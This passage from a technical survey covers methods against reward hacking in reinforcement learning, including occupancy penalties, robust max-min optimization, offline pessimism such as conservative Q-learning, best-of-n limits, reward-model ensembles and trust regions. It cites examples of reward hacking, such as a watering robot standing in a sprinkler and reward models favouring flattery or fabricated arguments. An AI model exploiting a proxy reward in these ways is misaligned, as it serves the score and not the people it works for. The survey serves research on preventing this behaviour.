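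Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on choices can't give the kind of guarantee they want. Their result covers KL, chi-squared and many other divergences, however the designers scale them. In the key part of their counterexample, the agent leaves a good state for a bad one, much like the earlier agent that may leave its task for good. The proxy ranks the bad state above the good one, but it is right about enough of the remaining task to correlate positively with the true reward overall.

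In an example with a discount factor of 0.99, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% per step, and a new policy leaves with probability 2%. The two policies differ by only 0.004 nats per decision in the good state, yet the bad state's share of the discounted time in the two states rises from 50% to 67%. As the horizon grows and the leaving probabilities fall to match, the difference per decision shrinks toward zero while the damage stays about the same.

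The two kinds of KL penalty are equal for a chatbot that writes one response. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this holds even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response. Agents that use tools or hold long conversations are different, because the outside world may respond unpredictably and different routes may lead to the same state.

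The theorem also uses chi-squared divergence, which restrains rare behavior more than KL does because it averages the plain ratio instead of its logarithm. As a result, the best policy under a chi-squared penalty raises the relative probability of a response in a straight line with its score, rather than exponentially. (Offline reinforcement learning has a related use for chi-squared, as a form of pessimism.)

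### Results in five environments

A program can look up the probability a policy gives each choice, but it can't directly look up how often the policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the new policy's behavior from the reference policy's. They computed the penalty from the discriminator's output, which estimates the log-ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. They named the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

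They tested it on the traffic and insulin simulations and on two other control tasks. In one, the policy sets lockdown levels during a pandemic, and the proxy omits the political cost. In the other, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, and the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered. They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward.

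| Environment | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
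| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |

The figures are median true rewards over five training runs. Without a penalty, every policy ended far below the reference policy. For insulin, penalties on doses prevented this drop but gave no improvement over the reference policy, while the occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the same kind of penalty achieved only 11%. A KL penalty on states alone did best there, with −10.24, so chi-squared is not always the better choice.

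Chi-squared had only a small advantage over KL for the language model. A separate language-model judge preferred the chi-squared model's responses to the reference policy's 52.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for KL. The difference in reliability may matter more. One of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, while all the chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54%. Chi-squared was also less sensitive to a badly chosen coefficient. It gave a higher true reward than the reference policy at five of the nine coefficients tested, compared with two for KL.

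The results in the table are optimistic, because the researchers picked the best coefficient for each method by looking at the true reward. Designers can't do that, and a poor choice can make the outcome much worse. In the traffic simulation, reducing the best chi-squared occupancy coefficient to a quarter of its value lowered the true reward from −1.15 thousand to −54.35 thousand, which is almost as bad as having no penalty.

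### Preparing for the worst possible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption about correlation. For each policy, they consider all the true rewards that have a correlation r with the proxy and find the one under which the policy does worst. They then look for the policy that does best in its own worst case.

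The worst case has an exact formula. Let g be the policy's proxy gain in standard deviations. The smallest possible true gain, also in standard deviations, is

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The main change from the earlier bound is the g² subtracted from the divergence. A policy has to move some distance to gain any proxy reward, and the formula penalizes only the drift beyond that distance, where in the worst case the true reward could fall without the proxy showing it. For the earlier example, with r = 0.8 and g = 2, the two results are as follows.

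| Chi-squared divergence | Bound from Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | −0.50 | −0.48 |

A policy needs a divergence of at least 4 to gain 2 standard deviations of proxy reward, so the first row has no unnecessary drift. The exact formula gives a considerably higher guaranteed gain there. Algebra shows that the two expressions always cross zero at the same divergence, so the newer formula changes the size of the guaranteed gain but not whether any gain is guaranteed.

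Liu and colleagues also found that the original version of ORPO updated the discriminator so few times that the policy still occasionally did things the reference policy had never done. In those cases the worst possible true reward has no lower limit. They trained the discriminator for longer and compared their max-min method with ORPO on all five tasks.

| Environment | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
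| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The worst cases are measured in standard deviations and exclude behavior that the reference policy never showed. The max-min method improved the worst case in every environment, often by a very large amount, but ORPO scored better on the actual true reward in traffic, tomatoes and language modeling. Guarding against every possible true reward can reduce performance on the actual one when it is not close to the worst case.

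The worst cases are also all negative. The reference policy scores exactly zero on this measure, so copying it would have given a better guarantee than any of these trained policies. Perfect optimization of the formula could not produce a score below zero, so the negative scores must come from imperfect training and estimation.

Many of the rewards in such a worst case are implausible. In a second version of their method, Liu and colleagues allow only weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. The worst case then becomes positive, 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. It falls to −0.12 and −0.17 when the true reward may also depend on features missing from the proxy, and missing features are a common reason proxies fail.

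Both methods depend on the correlation r, which designers rarely know. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in the traffic simulation, and only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 led to more true reward than the reference policy did. They suggest estimating r by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behavior, then using the lower end of the confidence interval. If 100 labels gave a correlation of 0.8, the lower end of a 95% interval would be about 0.72. A proxy gain of 2 standard deviations would then lose its guarantee at a divergence of about 8 instead of 11.

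### Whether large-scale training keeps the penalty

The KL penalty is still typical when the reward is a learned model of human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) gives the traditional reason, that a policy trained only on the reward model's score may exploit that model's errors.

Practice is more divided for reasoning models, which often learn from automatic checks such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *DAPO* (2025), a large-scale training system, drops the penalty entirely. It argues that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, so restricting the distance is unnecessary. It also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, to avoid reward hacking. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, omits the penalty too, partly to avoid keeping a second copy of the model in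 memory to compute it. The paper adds that models diverge substantially from their starting points even with the penalty.

The case for dropping the penalty is weaker over long training runs. *APO* (2025) reports training a model to reason about images and text, with and without the penalty. The version without it did better on a mathematical benchmark for most of training, but later declined while the other kept improving. It was also worse on general benchmarks throughout, which the paper attributes to forgetting. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), when developers removed the penalty during reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, the model's outputs lost their variety and the reward eventually crashed. The probabilities computed by the program that generated text and the one that updated the model also drifted apart without limit. The penalty may therefore have been partly compensating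 for a numerical problem, which the developers also addressed separately.

These benefits concern stability, memory and variety more than errors in the proxy, so they fit Korbak and colleagues' argument about distribution collapse better than the guarantee for correlated proxies. Even these benefits are limited. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a stronger penalty kept training from making a theorem-proving model's repeated attempts less successful, but the trained model was not substantially better than the original.

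Automatic checks do not remove the original reason for the penalty either. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a check on the final answer gives the same score to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented explanation.

Some developers keep the penalty but move the reference point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference policy with the latest policy worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{R/\beta}$, so i rounds lead to the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/i. The penalty stays at full strength in every round but no longer limits the total distance from the original policy.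 In the earlier example with β = 1, the rare response would become 1.5% likely after one round, 69% after two and 99.998% after four.

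## Third view: assume low value where data are missing

Pessimism accounts for missing data directly by scoring options lower when there is less evidence about them. A penalty on drift instead depends on how far a policy has moved, regardless of how well the evaluator's data cover the region it has moved into.

The idea comes mainly from offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records of past treatments or a large collection of human driving data. This avoids letting a half-trained policy experiment on patients or in traffic, which would be dangerous. Papers in this field call the policy that collected the data the behavior policy, and it has the same role as the reference policy in earlier sections.

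### How one wrong estimate spreads

Many reinforcement learning methods learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward an agent will earn if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. They improve the estimate with an update called a backup:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The dataset supplies the reward r and the next state s′, but the maximum covers every action available in s′, including actions that nobody took there. A neural network estimates the values of those actions by extrapolating from other data, and the maximum tends to select the action whose value the network overestimates most. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the error now spreads to other value estimates.

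Suppose the data contain two actions in s′, both worth 1, and the network estimates 10 for a third that never appears. With γ = 0.9, the backup gives a value of 9 to the action that leads to s′ and 8.1 to the action before that. Ten steps back, the error still produces a value of 3.5. The values of these earlier actions are wrong even if the actions are common in the data.

The error can also compound. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. With γ = 0.99, its true value is 100. If the network's estimate for some action missing from the data is always 5% higher, each backup replaces the estimate Q with 1 + 0.99 × 1.05 × Q. Starting from the true value, the estimate reaches about 6,000 after 100 backups and keeps growing.

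*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this problem extrapolation error. An agent that can act usually corrects the error by trying the actions it estimates highly and seeing the results, but an offline agent can't try them.

They demonstrated the problem on Hopper, the simulated robot that Carey later used. In each of three tests, one agent collected the data and a second agent learned from them without acting. In the first test, the data came from a million steps of behavior made deliberately noisy to cover many states and actions. In the second, both agents trained simultaneously, with the same algorithm and data. In the third, an expert policy collected the data.

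In all three tests, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The second test is the most surprising, since the agents differed only in their starting networks and in which of them chose the actions. The gap appeared in every trial. The expert's data didn't help either, because the offline agent soon switched to other actions whose value it overestimated.

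### Choosing only familiar actions

Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). It trains a generative model to propose n actions that resemble the data for the current state. A second network can adjust each proposal by up to Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ is equivalent to imitation when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ grow.

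A simpler version applies to tasks with finitely many states and predictable outcomes. If the dataset consists of complete runs, the learned policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the data. One observation of each transition is enough, because the same action in the same state always has the same outcome.

In the simulated-robot experiments, BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behavior policy (the one that collected the data) in every task, though plain imitation did best on expert data. BCQ also did much better than an expert that took random actions 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. On Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods did worse than the behavior policy, and that a version of BCQ did best.

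### Lower confidence bounds

BCQ rules out unfamiliar actions. A more general approach keeps every action available but lowers each one's estimated value by an amount that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) analyzes this approach, starting with the case of a single decision.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 tries of one action, which is worth 0.5 on average, and one try each of 20 other actions, all worth 0. Every try includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the average of N tries has a standard error of 1/√N. The best of the 20 single results is 1.87 on average, so choosing the action with the highest average would select a worthless one about 99.9% of the time.

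If we subtract three standard errors from each average, the familiar action drops from about 0.5 to about 0.2, while each of the others drops by 3 points. The familiar action then scores highest in all but about 1.4% of cases.

Agents that can experiment often add a bonus for uncertainty instead, which encourages exploration. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the same bonus with its sign flipped.

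The guarantee has a short proof. Let V(a) be the true value of an action, V̂(a) its estimate and Γ(a) its penalty, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. If â has the highest penalized estimate, then for any other action a,

$$V(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat V(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat V(a)-\Gamma(a)\;\ge\;V(a)-2\,\Gamma(a)$$

The chosen action is therefore at most 2Γ(a) worse than a. Without the penalties, the same argument allows a loss of up to Γ(a) + Γ(â), which includes the uncertainty of the chosen action, and selection favors actions with large uncertainty.

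For tasks with H steps, Jin and colleagues work backward from the last step and subtract a penalty in every backup. If the penalties are large enough to cover the errors, the loss compared with the best policy π\* is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

The average is over the states the best policy would reach and the actions it would take there, so only those need good coverage. The dataset may contain almost nothing about the alternatives. Many earlier theories required data about all states and actions, which real datasets seldom provide.

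Jin and colleagues also study tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in some known features. When the data cover the best policy's path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded runs. They prove that no method can improve on this except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps. A formula gives a valid penalty in these tasks, but deep networks have no comparable formula, so practical methods use a different approach.

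### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, don't estimate uncertainty at all. Instead, they change the loss that trains Q. If y is the usual backup target and D is the dataset, the loss is

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

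The logarithm of the sum is a soft version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers the values of the actions that currently score highest, which the policy favors. The next term has a minus sign, so minimizing the loss raises the values of actions in the data. The last term fits Q to the backup targets as usual, and α sets the amount of pessimism.

A simpler version shows the effect on each action. Replace the soft maximum with the average of Q under a policy π, and suppose that Q is a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

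$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

where π₀ is the behavior policy. Suppose the data contain action A 95% of the time and action B 5% of the time, and the new policy picks each half the time. The loss then lowers the value of B by 9α and raises that of A by 0.47α. The average under the new policy falls by 4.26α, which is α times the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. Kumar and colleagues prove that choosing a policy by such values amounts to maximizing its estimated return minus a chi-squared penalty. The same penalty that appeared in online training thus arises here from lowering the value estimates.

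With a large enough α, the result is a lower bound on the policy's average value in each state. It isn't a lower bound for every action, so A's value in the example may well be too high. Leaving out the term that raises values would give a bound for every action, but a much looser one. On one Hopper dataset, that version underestimated the policy's value by 157, compared with 7 for the full loss.

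The bound requires a smaller α as the data grow. It also holds only if the policy changes slowly during training. The proofs cover tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but Kumar and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of deep networks for later work.

They tested the method on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The table compares the method with imitation and the best of three earlier methods that keep the policy close to the behavior policy.

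| Task and data | Imitation | Best policy constraint | Conservative Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, expert | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, medium quality | 29.0 | 47.6 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walking robot, random and expert | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robotic hand with pen, imitated data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

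The method helped most when the data mixed good and bad behavior, or when a good policy had to combine parts of different runs, as in the mazes. It helped little with expert data. The paper says that only conservative Q-learning improved on imitation in the robotic-hand tasks, but imitation scored clearly higher in the last row.

On Atari games, conservative Q-learning's advantage was largest when data were scarce. With 1% of the usual data, it scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, while the better of two other methods scored 384. With 10% of the data, one of the other methods outscored it on two of the five games.

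### Designs that fool a learned scorer

The same problem arises when researchers look for a new protein or material using only the results of past experiments. They can train a network to predict how good a design is, then change a design step by step to raise the prediction. Most possible designs are useless or invalid, so a search that goes beyond the data easily finds one that the network badly overrates.

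Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, trained the network to give lower scores to the designs this search would reach. During training, they started from known designs and took 50 steps in the direction that raised the predicted score. They then lowered the predicted scores of the designs they reached and raised those of the known designs, while still fitting the experimental results. The final search also took 50 steps, starting from the best known design, so it stayed roughly within the region where training had lowered the scores. A longer or more sophisticated search could leave that region, though they found that results were stable when they varied the number of steps.

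The method was tested on seven tasks, including the design of protein sequences, superconducting materials, robot bodies and neural network weights. It did best on four, and overall it beat the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16. If the pessimism is too strong, every unfamiliar design gets a low score and the search can't leave the data at all.

### Best-of-n and the limits of a reward model

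Answering one prompt with a language model is a single-step offline problem. The reward model has learned from a fixed set of labels, and the system must choose a response without seeing its true reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method can do in this situation.

Their answer depends on two quantities. One is ε², the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. The other is the coverage coefficient of a better policy π\* that one would like to match:

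$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

This is the chi-squared divergence plus one, so a large C means poor coverage. If the reference policy gives good answers 5% of the time and π\* gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions, C is 20.

A reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about those good answers. If all of its error falls on them, the typical error there is √20 × ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.22, which may be enough to make good answers look ordinary. Huang and colleagues prove that for every method there is some case where the loss compared with π\* is at least

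$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This minimum is 0.056 in the example. If only one answer in 1,000 were good, it would be 0.40. More computation can't reduce it, because the missing information is about the true reward.

Best-of-n may do considerably worse than this limit. It makes no response more than n times as likely as before, so the average error on its chosen responses is at most √(nε²). With ε = 0.05, that is 0.5 for n = 100. Ignoring constants, Huang and colleagues show that the loss is at most

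$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough n. The first term reflects the risk of not drawing a good response, and it falls as n grows. The second reflects the reward model's errors and keeps rising. They construct cases where the loss really does grow in this way.

Even with the best n, the loss of best-of-n shrinks only as ε to the power 2/3. Cutting the reward model's error to a thousandth would reduce the theoretical minimum loss a thousandfold, but might reduce the loss of best-of-n only a hundredfold. However, a well-chosen n is nearly optimal when π\* makes no single response far more likely than the reference policy does.

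### Sampling that does not get worse with more draws

Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the amount of pessimism from the number of samples. It aims for the policy that is best under a chi-squared penalty with coefficient β. That policy gives each response the probability

$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where r̂ is the reward model's score and λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

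Suppose the scores of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β = 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8. Responses that score below it are never chosen. Above it, the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability rises linearly with its score, reaching 10 at a score of 1.

To sample from this policy, the method first draws some responses to estimate the cutoff. It then goes through responses in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to how much more likely the formula makes it, and returns the first it accepts. In the example, it always accepts a response with a score of 1 and accepts one with a score of 0.9 half the time. Sampling takes about ten draws on average. Raising the limit from 1,000 draws to 100,000 makes almost no difference, whereas best-of-n would move further into the extreme scores.

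The number of draws needed to sample from a KL-penalized policy in the same way can grow exponentially with 1/β. For the chi-squared version, it grows roughly in proportion to 1/β.

With β = ε/√C, the method reaches the theoretical minimum, up to a constant factor, but designers usually know neither ε nor C. For any fixed β, though, more sampling can't push the expected reward below a certain level, but it may still decline toward that level if it starts above it.

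The researchers tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the reference policy, a small model called Phi-3-Mini.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best of 8,192 | Chi-squared sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
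| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

The uncertainties are about one percentage point, so the difference is clear only in the first row. With that reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy kept rising. Pessimism prevented the fall in accuracy with a weak reward model but didn't improve accuracy with a good one. The comparison also favors the new method, because the researchers picked its best β but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

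Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because of the task. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a policy can always be right without strongly favoring any particular right answer. This is the exception where best-of-n is nearly optimal. They expect larger differences in tasks such as grading whole proofs, but they didn't test this.

### A one-line change to preference training

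Policy training can also include pessimism. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) modify DPO, which trains directly on pairs of responses. DPO treats β ln z as a response's reward, where z is the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, uses β(z + ln z) instead.

Because of the extra z, a large increase in probability requires a much larger reward gap. Suppose β = 1, the data imply a reward gap of 5 between two responses, and the rejected one keeps its old probability. DPO makes the preferred response 148 times as likely as before, while the new method makes it about 4.5 times as likely.

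The amount of data needed to match a policy then depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas without pessimism it can depend on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The paper proves that a KL penalty is too weak to give the better guarantee in general. It also shows that adding an imitation term to DPO, a fix other researchers had proposed, can fail when the set of possible policies is not convex.

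The guarantee assumes that preferences come from an underlying reward for each response. For more general preferences, which can be circular, the paper proves that no method can have such a guarantee. The guarantee also requires plenty of data. In the earlier example with three responses, where nobody had rated C, the new loss is still lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, even if the policy almost always gives C.

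### Using several evaluators

Another way to detect missing evidence is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same labels, each with different random starting values in the final layer and a different data order. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

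Suppose the five models give one response scores of 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and all give another response 1.8. The first response ranks higher by mean score (2 to 1.8), but the second ranks higher by lowest score (1.8 to 1) and by the mean minus half the variance (1.8 to 1.4).

The experiments followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in most runs, proxies of 44 million parameters. The researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among human labelers. They applied best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, or about 8.4 nats.

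Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average for single reward models by up to about 30% with accurate labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Both pessimistic scores prevented overoptimization, but the mean did not when labels were noisy. Ensembles also helped with the larger proxies, including one with 1.3 billion parameters.

In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final score substantially, so pessimistic scoring and a KL penalty seem to work better together than either does alone.

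### Too much pessimism, or too little where it matters

Critics most often complain that pessimism can turn learning into imitation. Suppose the earlier example with 21 actions had one more, which is worth 1 and appears four times in the data. Subtracting three standard errors would bring its average score down to −0.5, so the method would usually pick the familiar action, which scores 0.2. The better action would have to appear about 15 times to overtake it. All the methods have a setting that controls this effect, but designers working offline can't test different settings by running the resulting policies.

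Kim and Oh (2026) try to reduce the excess in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by using rewards from several consecutive steps of a recorded run in each backup, instead of relying on a value estimate after one step. Their estimates therefore stay closer to the behavior policy's actual value and need less correction. They report that their method is guaranteed to do at least as well as the behavior policy, and that it consistently gets better D4RL results than methods with one-step backups.

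Pessimism can also be too weak where it is most needed, because its guarantees require penalties at least as large as the errors. Kumar and colleagues tested the common practice of training several Q-networks and using the lowest estimate of the policy's value. On one Hopper dataset, the lowest of two estimates was about 3.7 million too high, and the lowest of 20 was still about 24,000 too high. On another, the lowest of 20 was 885,000 too high. Reward-model ensembles probably have a milder version of this problem, because they learn directly from labels, without Bellman backups that multiply their errors.

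Still, an ensemble can only detect errors its members disagree on. Coste and colleagues' five models shared their data and nearly all their starting weights, so they could easily share mistakes. If all five overrate a response by the same amount, the variance is zero and the penalty disappears.

Pessimism also assumes that the rewards in the dataset are correct. This is often reasonable in offline robotics, but human preference labels are themselves a proxy. If labelers have approved many arguments that look valid but are fabricated, the evaluator has plenty of data to support scoring such arguments highly, so a penalty for missing data won't lower their scores.

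## Fourth view: take small steps and measure again

A system that can still act and collect data can move a short way, measure again, and repeat, so it doesn't have to guess at the value of distant options. The idea comes from numerical optimization, where it has been called "trust region" since at least the early 1980s.

### Trusting a model within a radius

When a function takes a lot of time or computation to evaluate, an optimizer can fit a simple model to it near the current point and pick the model's best point within some radius. It then evaluates the true function there and compares the actual gain with the predicted gain. It increases the radius if the two are close and shrinks it if the prediction was far too high.

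For example, let the function be 10x − x², and let the model at x = 0 be the straight line 10x. With a radius of 9, the model predicts a gain of 90, but the actual gain is only 9. The optimizer cuts the radius to 3, where the model predicts 30 and the actual gain is 21. This prediction is accurate enough for the optimizer to accept the step and fit a new model at x = 3.

A straight-line model always pushes the step to the edge of the radius, but the optimizer checks every step against the true function.

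### Trust-region policy optimization

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Their method, TRPO, starts from the advantage A(s, a), which is how much more total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s instead of following its current policy there. An exact formula gives the return of a new policy π′ in terms of the old policy's advantages, but it requires knowing how often π′ would visit each state. TRPO uses the old policy's visits instead:

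$$L(\pi')=J(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\mu_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a)$$

This surrogate objective is the local model, and data from the old policy are enough to estimate it. It is accurate for small changes to the policy. If the two policies choose differently with probability at most α in any state, the surrogate correctly accounts for the first time they differ. Errors arise only when they differ a second time, in a state the old policy might not have reached, so the error shrinks with α².

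Schulman and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the true return:

$$J(\pi')\;\ge\;L(\pi')-C\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The KL divergence here averages over the old policy's choices instead of the new policy's, which makes little difference for most small steps. If π′ equals π, the bound equals the current return, so a policy that maximizes the bound can't have a lower return than the current one. Repeating the process therefore never lowers the return.

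The guarantee requires tiny steps. Suppose γ = 0.99 and no advantage is larger than 1, which makes C 39,600. For a step of 0.01 nats, the penalty is 396, while the surrogate can rise by at most about 14. The bound can guarantee an improvement only for steps below about 0.000013 nats.

TRPO therefore drops the penalty and maximizes the surrogate within a fixed radius δ, which the researchers set at 0.01 nats in all their experiments. It also limits the average divergence over states instead of the maximum, which is too hard to compute. To find a step, it calculates the gradient g of the surrogate and a matrix F that describes how fast the divergence grows as the policy's parameters change. The search direction is s = F⁻¹g. A step of length c in this direction has a divergence of about ½c²sᵀFs, and setting that equal to δ gives

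$$c=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{s^{\top}Fs}}$$

If the gradient is half as strong, s is half as long and c doubles, so the policy moves just as far. The method then shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the measured divergence is within the limit. When the researchers left out this check, they occasionally saw steps that ruined the policy.

The fixed radius worked well in practice. TRPO learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to learn to hop or walk forward. But TRPO omits the part of the original idea that compares the predicted gain with the actual gain to resize the radius. Its final check uses the surrogate, which comes from the same data as the step.

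### Why clipping is not a strict limit

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the radius with something easier to program. Let r be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. For each action in the data, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(rA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more likely improves the objective until r reaches 1.2, and then has no further effect. For a bad action, the benefit of lowering the probability ends at 0.8.

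In a comparison on seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and having no limit averaged −0.39.

However, clipping only removes the incentive to move a ratio further outside the range, and nothing pulls it back once it is there. One neural network computes the probabilities of all actions, so an update that favors one action may change the probability of another that has already passed its limit. A single large update can also move a ratio past the limit.

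*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) measured how often this happens. On three tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the range. On every task tested, the largest ratio exceeded 4, although the upper limit was 1.2. The paper still found that clipping restrained the policy to some extent.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) likewise found that neither PPO nor TRPO kept ratios within PPO's range, but that the average KL divergence of each update stayed small. Both can be true because a large ratio for a rare action adds little to the average. If an action's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, its ratio is 4 but the divergence is only about 0.0025 nats. Two versions of PPO with the same clipping rule also had different patterns of divergence over training, so other implementation details also affect how far each update goes. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping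 in PPO* (2022) cites a proof that clipping can't guarantee any bound on the KL divergence.

### A region that moves with the policy

Even a strictly enforced trust region would not keep a policy where its reward is valid. TRPO and PPO limit each update because their advantage estimates come from the previous policy's behavior and soon become outdated. After the update, the agent collects new data and the estimates become accurate again, but they still measure the same reward. If a reward model overrates flattery, the new estimates will correctly reflect that flattery earns more reward, and the next update will favor it further. TRPO's theorem applies to whatever reward the designers supply, so for a flawed proxy it guarantees steady improvement on the proxy.

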